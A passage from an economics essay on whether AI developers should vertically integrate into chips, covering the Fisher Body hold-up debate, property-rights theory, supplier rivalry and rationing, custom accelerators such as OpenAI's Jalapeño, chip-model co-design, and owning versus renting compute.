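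Economists repeated this story for two decades. Then Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, examined the trial records and company letters and concluded that no hold-up had occurred. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. The body plants Fisher built from 1922 to 1925 were near GM plants, in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint and elsewhere. By then several of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's board and one ran Cadillac, which makes it hard to believe that they were cheating the company. Coase did find a real dispute in late 1925, when GM wanted to replace Fisher's Detroit plant with one in Flint. The Fishers had other customers, whom they could supply more cheaply from Detroit.

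Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, accepts that the plants stood side by side but argues that Fisher still held up GM. He sees Fisher's reluctance to build there as a threat, and places the hold-up in the negotiations that followed. If the threat worked, there would be no badly placed factory to show for it. For example, GM paid for the body plant at Tarrytown, New York. Coase thought it normal for a customer to pay for equipment that serves only that customer, but the payment could also have been Fisher's price for cooperating. Other scholars explain the merger by the need to learn together or to coordinate production and stocks, according to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006).

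The case is therefore weak support for the theory. It is more useful as a warning that a majority shareholding may not give control. GM held 60%, but a voting trust required the Fisher side's consent for five years and GM could name only half the directors.

Coase also described A. O. Smith, a supplier that GM never needed to buy. It made car frames in Milwaukee on highly automated equipment, much of it useful only for GM's models, and shipped them hundreds of miles to Michigan. The two firms worked well together under contract for decades.

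### Who decides what the contract leaves out

No contract can cover every event. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) defined ownership of an asset as holding the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide anything the contract does not mention. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one, and can charge for agreeing.

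Grossman and Hart doubted that buying a supplier ends opportunism, since the supplier's manager is just as self-interested after becoming an employee. The purchase changes who holds the residual rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A manager who loses them has less reason to make an effort that no contract can specify, because someone else will decide how the results are used. The new owner also can't credibly promise to interfere only when it would help. Integration therefore has a drawback even when everybody behaves well.

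A small example, based on the version of this model in Lafontaine and Slade, shows the trade-off. A chip designer and a model developer work together on an accelerator. Each unit of the designer's effort adds 20 to the project's value, and each unit of the developer's adds 10. For either side, n units of effort cost n²/2, so the ideal amounts are 20 units from the designer and 10 from the developer. The two sides bargain over the value after the work is done. Each gets what it would have if talks failed, plus half of the gain from agreeing. If talks fail, the owner of the design keeps 60% of the value its own effort added, and the other side keeps nothing. An owner therefore recovers 80% of the value of its effort, and a non-owner recovers 50%.

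| Owner of the design | Designer's effort | Developer's effort | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 16 | 5 | 229.5 |
| Developer | 10 | 8 | 198 |
| Ideal, if contracts could specify effort | 20 | 10 | 250 |

The developer would do better to own the chip design only if its own effort adds more value than the designer's. For a first chip, the design partner's circuit engineers probably contribute most, which favours leaving them independent. The case for owning the design becomes stronger as the developer learns what its future models will need.

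### Evidence from other industries

Lafontaine and Slade gathered the statistical tests of these theories, mostly on industries such as car parts, shipbuilding, chemicals and trucking. All five studies of physical specificity found that it was associated with more integration, three of them at the usual level of statistical significance. Six of the seven studies of specialised skills also found an association with more integration. One of these, Monteverde and Teece (1982), looked at a case fairly close to chip design and found that car makers were more likely to produce a part in-house the more engineering effort it took. Firms also integrated more when a late delivery could stop other work. The results on location were inconclusive.

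One study in the survey, by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that British manufacturers integrated less when the supplier's industry did a lot of research, and more when the buyer's did. Grossman and Hart's theory would predict this if owning an inventive supplier makes it less inventive, but hold-up theory alone does not. In AI, both the chip designer and the model developer spend heavily on research, so the finding gives reasons both for and against integration.

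The evidence has other weaknesses. Many of the studies rely on managers' own ratings of how specialised a part is, and most compare firms at a single moment. A company might specialise a part because it already makes it in-house, in which case the theory has cause and effect backwards. Hold-up needs both a specific asset and an incomplete contract. Few researchers tested the two together, but those who did found support. Direct tests of the property-rights theory were rare by 2007, though Antràs's *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global* later reviewed suggestive evidence for it from international trade. The pattern is still consistent enough to believe that companies tend to own specific assets, but it is weaker evidence on whether those that do make more money.

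### Price, rationing and rivalry

A developer that complains about depending on a supplier may be worried about the supplier's prices, its deliveries or its own products, and each worry has a different remedy.

A supplier can raise its price until switching becomes cheaper for the customer than staying. If moving a model to other chips would cost $200 million, the supplier can charge nearly that much above the market price before the developer moves. A long fixed-price contract helps protect the developer, and so does software that runs on more than one kind of chip.

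Rationing can hurt a developer that has made no supplier-specific investment. If every seller has sold out, the developer cannot switch to another, even if its software is perfectly portable. It then delays a training run or turns customers away, and may lose much more than it would have from a price rise. The developer needs a contract that reserves a quantity, because one that fixes only the price does not guarantee supply. In return, it usually has to commit to paying for that quantity.

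Any supplier gains when its customers grow, but one that sells its own models also picks up some of the business they lose. It may therefore profit from delivering late or keeping the newest chips for itself. Economists call this practice foreclosure.

### Google as Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and rival

Google is Anthropic's shareholder as well as its supplier and rival. In June 2026 it owned about 14% of the company, with a contractual cap of 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). In April it had committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion immediate and the rest dependent on milestones.

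Invented but plausible figures show how these interests combine. Suppose Anthropic earns $100 from work that it runs on rented TPUs. It pays Google $50, of which $20 is Google's profit, and keeps $30 after its other costs. Google's 14% stake gives it a claim on about $4 of that $30, so refusing to supply Anthropic would cost Google about $24. If Google earned $50 on every $100 of business that moved from Claude to Gemini, it would gain by refusing only if nearly half of the business Claude lost went to Gemini. Many customers might choose ChatGPT instead, and others would stay with Claude because Anthropic could move some of its work to Amazon's or Nvidia's chips.

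During a shortage, if Google has its own customers waiting for computing power, it can earn the $50 by giving the TPUs to Gemini, without winning any customers from Claude. Google would then have a reason to supply Anthropic with less even if Anthropic were not a competitor.

Google's conduct so far doesn't look like foreclosure. In October 2025 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, and it later invested more money in the company. Outsiders would find it hard to see a subtler disadvantage, such as later access to each new generation of chips, and Google's interests could change if Gemini became the obvious substitute for Claude. But *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026), citing Reuters, attributes Anthropic's own chip project to a shortage of processors.

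### Whether a custom chip relieves a shortage

A custom chip can relieve a shortage only if it avoids the stage that is short, and it passes through nearly all the same stages as Nvidia's chips:

1. Engineers design the chip. This is the stage that the developer takes over, but Nvidia isn't short of designs, and it can use one design for millions of chips.
2. A foundry manufactures it. TSMC makes most cutting-edge chips, and its executives have repeatedly said that demand exceeds supply, according to Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline*. Samsung is an alternative, and Intel's processes have lagged. All the advanced factories need ASML's machines.
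3. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly.
4. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit.
5. The finished accelerators need a building with enough power and cooling.

The developer therefore competes with Nvidia for the same factory time and memory. The project is also slow. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Axios that a firm starting a design now would wait three years for silicon. Some projects, such as Google's first TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño, were quicker. Even so, Nvidia expects supply to stay short until at least about the end of 2027, so a chip started in December 2026 could easily arrive after the shortage it was meant to relieve.

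A custom chip can reduce total computing power when memory is the scarce part. Suppose a merchant chip uses eight memory stacks, while a custom chip uses six and does 60% as much work. With 2,400 stacks, manufacturers could make 300 merchant chips or 400 custom ones, but the 400 custom chips would do only as much work as 240 merchant chips. Because the custom chip uses 75% as much memory, it would have to do more than 75% as much work to add computing power. An inference chip that needs little memory could do that, but a slower copy of a GPU would not.

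A developer that designs its own chip may benefit even if the industry does not, because it can place its own orders and Nvidia no longer decides how many accelerators it gets. Its gain is mostly another buyer's loss, unless the new chip uses manufacturing capacity that would otherwise be idle. Samsung's factories might have idle capacity, and Axios mentions reported talks between Samsung and Anthropic. But a chip made there would still need memory and a site.

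### Mapping the chokepoints

Cen and colleagues tried to measure this kind of dependence across the whole industry. They started from 36 model developers and searched Google for partnerships, investments and other deals in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded who supplied, funded or owned whom. The cleaned network contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked fifty records by hand. Forty-five were right in every detail, one gave the wrong status for a deal, and they could no longer check the sources for the other four.

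TSMC ranked furthest upstream. Computing and hardware was the most concentrated part of the network. It included 740 organisations, but its links were as concentrated as if 18 organisations shared them equally. The equivalent figure for models was about 28 out of 1,204.

To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues divided the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's partners in other clusters. In computing, Nvidia had 165 such partners and AMD, the runner-up, had 48. TSMC came eighth with 27, but the method counts publicly documented relationships whatever their size, so a foundry with a few enormous customers looks less important than a chip seller with many small ones. The search also favoured English-language sources and organisations close to the large developers, and it could not pick up confidential contracts. The dataset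 is good evidence that the industry depends on a small group of hardware firms, but it doesn't measure how much computing the world would lose if one of them stopped operating.

Google and Anthropic appear together in the records in 44 of the 48 months, with investment ties in 40 and supply ties in 34.

### The chip as a bargaining threat

A custom chip can save a developer money even if the developer hardly uses it, because having an alternative helps it negotiate a lower price from its supplier. Rasgon told Axios that a buyer negotiating with Jensen Huang wants "something in my pocket". Economists call this an outside option, meaning what each side would get if the talks failed.

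In the base case of the break-even calculation, a merchant chip sells for $30,000 and costs Nvidia $7,500 to make, while the custom chips needed to do the same work cost $20,000. Once the custom chip exists, the developer has no reason to pay more than $20,000 for the merchant chip, and Nvidia gains from any price above $7,500. If they split the difference, the price is $13,750. By spending $500 million on the design, the developer saves about $1.6 billion on 100,000 merchant chips compared with the original price, without producing the custom chip in volume.

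A developer's threat to switch to its own chip can win a lower price from Nvidia only if the developer has a chip that runs its models and a foundry with room to make it, and only if Nvidia needs the sale. If another customer is waiting to pay $30,000 for the same accelerator, Nvidia loses nothing when the developer walks away and has no reason to cut its price. That is probably why Nvidia could raise prices in 2026 while nearly every large customer was working on a chip of its own. A custom chip gives a developer the most bargaining power when accelerators are plentiful, so a developer that starts designing one during a shortage is partly betting that the shortage will end.

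There is little evidence of supplier concessions because large buyers don't publish what they pay. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware because Google's TPUs offered an alternative, even though OpenAI had not yet deployed any. Such concessions may not show up as lower prices, because Nvidia also gives discounts through financing.

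The OpenAI example involved another supplier's chip, which is a much cheaper threat than a chip of one's own. If a hundred engineers, at $500,000 each, needed a year to make a developer's software run well on a second kind of accelerator, the work would cost $50 million, a tenth of the price of a new design. IBM used the same tactic in the early 1980s, when it insisted on a second manufacturer, which became AMD, for the Intel processor in its personal computer. Anthropic's mixture of TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs gives it similar leverage, along with some protection if one supplier rations its chips or turns hostile.

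When a developer uses several suppliers, its engineers have to maintain the same software for each kind of chip, and its smaller orders may earn smaller discounts. A developer that buys from both Google and Nvidia has two sellers to bargain with, but may still be exposed to a shortage at a single manufacturer, because TSMC makes chips for both.

A developer can go further and integrate partially, running its steady, predictable work on its own chips and buying or renting merchant chips for everything else. Its own chips then stay busy, and the suppliers absorb the swings in demand. The developer also learns what an accelerator costs to make, which helps in negotiations. Some of this spending is purely insurance, like the spare presses that worried publishers keep in Klein and colleagues' account. But a small chip programme can be justified even if its chips never pay for themselves, because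 it can win the developer better terms on its much larger purchases from suppliers.

### Supply cut off by a government

Suppliers are often willing to sell to Chinese developers but are restricted by law. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it later restricted high-bandwidth memory too. Neither a long contract nor a higher price protects a buyer from these restrictions. Grossman and Hart made an exception in their definition of ownership for rights that a government has taken by force.

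In the base case, a custom chip that did 40% of the merchant chip's work could never recover its design cost. But if a ban makes the merchant chip unavailable, the alternative is no chip at all, and even the slower custom chip may be well worth having. Chinese firms therefore have a stronger reason than American ones to design their own accelerators. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, is working on one, according to a Reuters report cited by Axios.

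However, the restrictions cover manufacturing as well as finished chips. American rules limit what foreign foundries may make for Chinese customers, and the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines. Chinese chip designers will probably have to use a domestic foundry such as SMIC, which works with older equipment and also makes chips for Huawei. If DeepSeek designed its own chip, it would still have to compete for scarce manufacturing capacity, as an American developer would in a shortage.

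DeepSeek could instead buy Ascend accelerators, which Huawei sells to other companies in China. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on them, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. Huawei also develops its own models, so it is both a supplier and a rival to DeepSeek, much as Google is to Anthropic. Designing its own chip would make DeepSeek less dependent on Huawei's designs and prices, but would do little to reduce its dependence on the foundry they would share.

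ByteDance planned to buy $14 billion of Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed it, about 18% more than it spent on them in 2025, according to a news report in the dataset of Cen and colleagues. The plan suggests that a large gap remains between Nvidia's chips and Chinese alternatives, since a buyer with good domestic options would have had less reason to spend so much on a supplier that a government could cut off again.

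## Designing chips and models together

Co-design means choosing a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the calculations in them) and a chip's design together, so that each suits the other. A custom chip that copied Nvidia's design could compete with Nvidia's chips only on price or supply, but a developer that knows what its next models will look like might also be able to make a chip that works better for them. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, makes OpenAI's case for co-design, arguing that AI progresses fastest "when the entire system improves together".

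### What a chip designer can trade

A lithography machine can print a chip of at most about 850 square millimetres in one exposure, and cooling limits how much power the chip can use. Anything a designer adds therefore takes room or power from something else.

A chip that uses fewer bits for each number can have smaller multipliers. In their 2017 paper on Google's first TPU, Norman Jouppi and colleagues noted that multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. Numbers with fewer bits are also quicker to fetch from memory. They are less exact, though, and how much rounding a model tolerates depends on how its developer trained it.

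A chip's memory size limits how large a model it can hold, and its memory bandwidth is the rate at which data reaches the arithmetic circuits. High-bandwidth memory beside the processor provides a lot of both but is expensive. Cerebras and Groq instead put a large amount of faster memory on the chip itself (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*), which leaves less area for arithmetic circuits.

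A large model needs many chips, and the links between them are much slower than memory. Jalapeño reads its own memory at 15.4 terabytes a second but exchanges data with other chips in its rack at 0.6 terabytes a second. A model that keeps related calculations on one chip spends less time waiting for data from other chips.

A GPU's flexibility uses chip area and power. A specialised chip saves some of both by leaving out the GPU's circuits for scheduling varied work, as All About Circuits points out, but its owner can't add them later if the work changes.

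### When memory sets the speed

*OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) lists the Jalapeño chip's speed as 13.4 million billion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and its memory as about 232 gigabytes. Suppose the chip runs a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters of half a byte each, or 100 gigabytes in total. To write one token, it multiplies and adds once for each parameter.

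Fetching the 100 gigabytes of parameters at 15.4 terabytes a second takes 6.5 milliseconds, while the 400 billion operations take 0.03 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their number would make almost no difference to the user.

The chip can waste less by generating tokens for many users at once, since it can read the parameters once for all of them. But each conversation also has a cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens, which the chip must read again for every new token. The table assumes a cache of 1 gigabyte per user, except in the last row.

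| Users at once | Data read for each step | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 GB | 6.6 ms | 0.03 ms | about 150 |
| 100 | 200 GB | 13.0 ms | 3.0 ms | 7,700 |
| 100, with a 0.2 GB cache each | 120 GB | 7.8 ms | 3.0 ms | 12,800 |

Even with a hundred users, the designer could remove half the arithmetic circuits without slowing the replies. The improvement in the last row comes from changing only the model.

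When the chip reads a prompt, by contrast, it can process 8,000 tokens together after fetching the parameters once, so it spends about 240 milliseconds on arithmetic and 6.5 on fetching. Removing half the arithmetic circuits would double the wait for a prompt to be read. The right balance between arithmetic and memory speed therefore depends on how long people's prompts and replies are, which a developer can measure from its own traffic.

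OpenAI calculated that the memory bandwidth of 128 Jalapeño chips would cap output at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for each user, but acknowledged that the real system falls well below that. Circuits also wait for data to cross the chip, so OpenAI gave each group of cores its own nearby slice of memory.

### When integration beats a standard interface

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained in *Design Rules* (2000) why so much of the computer industry works without integration. In a modular product, the designers of each part follow shared rules about how the parts connect and can otherwise work independently. IBM set such rules for its System/360 computers in 1964, and other companies were soon selling compatible disk drives.

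Baldwin and Clark treated modularity as a set of options. Suppose the improvement from a new design is uncertain, averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. A firm that can keep its old design whenever the new one is worse expects to gain about 0.4σ. If it splits the design into j equal, independent modules and keeps only the new modules that are better, the expected gain rises to 0.4σ√j. Treating the chip and the model as two modules would therefore make the expected gain 41% larger than treating them as one.

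Modularity also lets a buyer choose among suppliers. If four chips' performance per dollar varied independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 20%, the best of them would on average be about 21% better than a typical one. A developer that committed to its own chip in advance would need a co-design gain of about that size to match a buyer who could pick the best of the four. If the developer also kept buying from others, its own chip would be a fifth candidate, and without such a gain it would raise the expected advantage of the best chip only to 23%.

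Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor argued in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) that the choice between designing parts together and using modular parts depends on how satisfied customers are. While a product is not good enough, companies compete on performance, and engineers who design the parts together can get more performance than a standard interface allows. Once the product is more than good enough, customers care more about price and convenience, and specialists making modular parts tend to win. A standard interface also works only if both sides can specify what matters, check that they have received it and predict how the rest of the product will respond.

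Christensen's theory is easier to apply in hindsight. In 2007 he predicted that the iPhone, a closely integrated product, would fail against established phone makers, but the phones that had seemed good enough turned out not to be.

Applied to accelerators, the argument for integration has five premises:

1. AI services are not yet fast or cheap enough for their users.
2. The best chip depends on the model, and the best model on the chip.
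3. A standard interface loses much of the benefit of fitting them to each other.
4. Common ownership recovers that benefit better than a contract does.
5. The gain is worth more than the choice of chips that the developer gives up.

AI services largely meet the first condition. Developers can't get all the computing they want, and an agent that takes fifty steps in sequence makes its user wait for each one. But a model that tidies up emails may already be good enough, which would favour cheap merchant chips for that part of the business. The worked example supports the second premise, because both the cache and the chip's bandwidth changed the result.

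The claim that the interface fails is harder to show. Thousands of companies buy GPUs, write programs for them and get good results, so the interface works well enough for ordinary use. The difficulty is with future models, because a developer that wants a chip to suit a model it will release in three years has to reveal its plans to Nvidia, which sells to all its rivals. The last two premises depend on what custom chips achieve and on how much a developer can do as only a customer.

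### Google's TPUs as a long experiment

Jouppi and colleagues traced the first TPU to a 2013 projection that Google's data centres would have to double their computing capacity if people searched by voice for three minutes a day. The engineers designed the chip around 65,536 small 8-bit multipliers. It was much faster than the GPU and CPU they compared it with, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

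Memory nevertheless held back four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested. The chip could do 92 trillion operations a second but fetch only 34 gigabytes a second from memory, and they estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have tripled the chip's performance. The engineers had full access to the company's workloads and still built a chip with too little memory bandwidth for most of them.

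In a 2023 paper, Jouppi and colleagues reported that the fourth generation was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size and used 1.3 to 1.9 times less power. The two papers compare different kinds of work, but the lead had clearly shrunk as Nvidia adapted its GPUs to neural networks. Google also found that circuits for the large lookup tables in recommendation models sped up those models five to seven times while using only about 5% of the chip's area and power.

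Google announced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in 2025. It can fetch about 1.6 numbers from memory for every thousand operations, compared with 0.37 for the first TPU and 2.3 for Jalapeño. Google's main efficiency claim was that Ironwood did twice as much work per watt as the previous TPU. That is good progress, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between Ironwood and a GPU.

### Jalapeño

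OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running finished language models but not for training, with Broadcom on 24 June 2026. OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), while Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, helped with the boards and racks.

In June OpenAI said that chip samples were running its GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark model in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. It also claimed that performance per watt was substantially better than the state of the art, but gave no figure and did not name the chip it was comparing against. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* advised treating the timeline as impressive and the performance as unverified.

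The nine months ran from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is handed over for manufacture. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says this is half the typical time. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño* for SemiAnalysis, count about sixteen months from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. They expect production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of it at the end of the year. Even this unusually fast project would therefore take more than three years from first hires to large-volume production.

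OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published on 25 August, compared the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems by running three openly available models on SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. At its highest throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Blackwell systems, and it finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast.

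Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, and the Nvidia chips at 1,200 and 1,400. Multiplying OpenAI's per-watt figures by these ratings gives the work done per chip, the measure that matters to a developer short of chips or memory.

| Model tested | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's work per watt (Nvidia = 1) | Jalapeño's work per chip (Nvidia = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
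| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

On the two larger models, a Jalapeño chip does less work than the Nvidia chip but uses half the power. OpenAI has reason to prefer that trade because, according to Shan and colleagues, its data centres are short of power, not money or floor space. OpenAI also reported gains of more than fifty times, but it got them by running both systems at the Nvidia system's fastest response speed, where Nvidia's throughput had almost collapsed. Those gains matter only to customers who will pay a lot for very quick replies.

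Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip's answers on a mathematics test were as good as those from Nvidia chips. They cautioned that OpenAI supplied all the numbers and that the benchmark used single requests of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Long conversations with agents put more strain on memory and the software that manages it. They also considered Vera Rubin a fairer comparison than Blackwell because it uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño.

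Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in Nvidia's published results, and about as many per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Jalapeño did not, and Shan and colleagues estimate that the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. Rubin's results should improve too, because its software was still immature.

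OpenAI's engineers did not design Jalapeño around any of the three public models, and Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip. Its measured gain on those models therefore comes mostly from specialising in language-model inference as a whole, which an independent chip company could also do. OpenAI says the advantage was larger on its own frontier models, which could mean that fitting the chip to them brings a further gain, but it has published no figures for them.

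OpenAI does draw on what it knows about its traffic in one design choice, using the same chips to read prompts and write replies. Operators of GPUs often use separate groups of chips for the two jobs, because they need different amounts of arithmetic and bandwidth. But the mix of work changes during the day and has shifted over the years with the rise of agents, so with separate groups, some chips would stand idle.

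OpenAI planned to start deploying its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is likely to buy 40% of the chips. OpenAI is also in talks to put about 300 megawatts of them in a data centre it would lease from SoftBank-backed SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. A rack of 128 chips with its host computers draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so the site could hold at most about 240,000 chips. That is well above the base-case break-even volume for a custom chip.

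### Using AI to design the chips

OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, said engineers started hundreds of AI agents to check the chip's design, adjust signal timing and reduce area. According to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the chip in early 2025. The models proposed changes that shrank the vector units' circuits by about 13% and the matrix units' by about 10%. In one multiplier, they cut the area by 15% and the delay from two clock cycles to one. These savings apply only to parts of the chip, so if the matrix units took up a third of it, a 10% saving there would free only about 3% of the total.

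When Anthropic confirmed its chip project in August 2026, it was hiring people who understood both hardware and software to co-design chips and models and make Claude faster and more efficient, the Milwaukee Sun reported. Later that month it hired Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU business until 2022 and delivered the first seven generations of the chips, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). By June it had already recruited Clive Chan, who had been the second chip engineer to join OpenAI, Seyfferth reported in *Anthropic eigene KI-Chips?* (2026).

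By November Anthropic was describing a team of fifteen that used Claude for engineering and design, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Its engineers estimated that Claude could make chip design faster than it is at Nvidia and AMD, but they were guessing at those companies' workflows and had no measured times from similar projects. Anthropic has published no performance figures for a chip. If it matched OpenAI's pace from its August announcement, it would tape out a chip around the end of 2027 and reach large volumes in late 2029.

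AI tools make vertical integration cheaper, but they also help the companies that sell chips. In November 2026 OpenAI published results from a collaboration with AMD, which sells GPUs to other companies. OpenAI's models rewrote circuits in AMD's flagship GPU and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% in some blocks. OpenAI judged that the work achieved about a year of normal progress in under five months, and AMD put some of the changes into chips it recently sent for manufacture. A model developer might keep its best design tools to itself for a while. If it sells them, as OpenAI does, its advantage in chip design depends on knowing its own workload better than AMD or Nvidia can.

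### Chips outlast model designs

The main objection to co-design is that a chip is harder to change than a model. Jalapeño's architects settled on a concept in late 2024. If most of the chips arrive in late 2027 and run for four years, decisions made in 2024 will have to suit the models of 2031.

Google's experience shows how much can change in that time. In July 2016, three kinds of neural network made up nearly all the work on its first TPUs. None was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which Google researchers did not publish until June 2017. By October 2022, transformers accounted for 57% of the work on the fourth-generation TPU, and recurrent networks had fallen to 2%, from 29% in 2016.

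Supporters of custom chips reply that a chip can be specialised and still programmable. Within two months, OpenAI's engineers and its coding tools got three models that were not in the original production plan running fast on Jalapeño. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out the main calculations. For some of these kernels, AI-written versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. This is good evidence that Jalapeño can run variations on current models well. But all three models are transformers that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they provide little evidence of how the chip would handle an architecture that needs a different balance of memory and arithmetic.

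Restricting a chip to inference also reduces the risk. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* observes that business customers choose a particular model and build software around it, so some models stay in service and need hardware for years. An ageing chip could run those models while newer chips run the latest ones. This works only if enough customers keep using the old models, and it doesn't help with training. OpenAI says it will continue to buy accelerators from Nvidia and others for both training and inference.

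A shorter design cycle lets the developer correct its mistakes sooner, and OpenAI is already far into developing a second generation. But Jalapeño's timetable plus four years of use comes to a little over seven years, so designing it in nine months instead of eighteen shortens that period by only about a tenth. The developer also still has to recover the cost of the chips it has already installed.

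Nvidia's customers face the same uncertainty, but they can draw on a much larger body of software. Since 2007 programmers have been writing for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and most new research runs on it first. Shan and colleagues think AI may soon remove this advantage. They saw OpenAI more than double Jalapeño's throughput at some response speeds in under two weeks. TechInsights, by contrast, regards immature software as the chip's weak point. Both can be right, because a coding model can tune a few important programs very quickly, but researchers with unusual ideas want to try them immediately on a machine that runs everything.

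A custom chip can also affect which ideas a developer tries. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whatever their merits. A company with 240,000 chips designed for one family of models has a strong reason to keep improving that family, and could be slow to adopt a better one. The break-even formula doesn't include this risk, which would be hard to estimate.

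### Co-design without owning the chip

DeepSeek offers the best test of whether co-design requires ownership. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes how the company fitted a model to 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export rules, and its links between chips in the same machine ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 on the unrestricted H100.

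DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 to work around weaknesses in the hardware. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, choosing among sets of parameters called experts. The engineers put each group of experts on a single machine and had each token use at most four groups, which reduced traffic over the slow network between machines. They did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. They also compressed the conversation cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 kilobytes for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes 7 gigabytes instead of 33, the same kind of saving as in the last row of the worked example.

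A buyer can therefore get much of the benefit of co-design, even with an inferior chip. But a buyer can't change the chip itself. Zhao and colleagues wanted the GPU to keep more digits when it added up the results of 8-bit multiplications, and they wanted better links between chips. They could only recommend these changes to hardware makers, whereas OpenAI could decide such things for Jalapeño.

Some customers gain more influence over chip design by working with their suppliers. Anthropic said in 2024 that its engineers wrote low-level programs for Amazon's Trainium chips and worked with Amazon on future generations. OpenAI has altered the circuits of an AMD GPU without owning any part of the design. In both cases the supplier makes the final decisions and can sell the improvements to the customer's competitors.

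That weakens, but doesn't remove, the case for owning a chip as a means of co-design. Ownership matters most when the developer's plans are too valuable to show a supplier, or when it wants a compromise that would not suit the supplier's other customers. Jalapeño's emphasis on work per watt may be an example, but Nvidia also competes on that measure, and all its customers are short of power. The benefits of co-design may also not stay exclusive to the developer. Other Chinese laboratories have adopted DeepSeek's compressed cache, which anyone could copy from the published paper. Jalapeño is harder for a rival to copy, but if the reported plans hold, Microsoft, which also develops models, will run two of every five Jalapeño chips.

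## Owning, leasing or renting computing capacity

After choosing an accelerator, either its own or a merchant chip, a developer can buy the machines and run them in its own building, lease them for several years, or rent time on machines that another company owns and operates. The choice depends largely on how busy the machines will be and whether the developer could survive a wrong guess about demand.

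### Fixed costs and utilisation

Nearly all the cost of owning an accelerator is fixed, meaning it stays the same however much the company uses the chip. At $60 billion a gigawatt and the density planned for the Portsmouth site, a GPU and its share of everything around it cost about $170,000, or nearly $4 for every hour of a five-year life. Electricity adds about 23 cents an hour, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

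Utilisation is the share of hours in which a chip does useful work. Suppose owning a chip costs $3 an hour whether or not the developer uses it, and renting the same chip costs $5 for each hour of use. Over 100 hours the owner pays $300, and so does a renter who needs the chip for 60 of them. In this example, owning is cheaper only when utilisation is above 60%.

The $5 hourly rent is realistic. SpaceX's initial deal to supply Anthropic covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That works out at about $5.27 an hour for each GPU.

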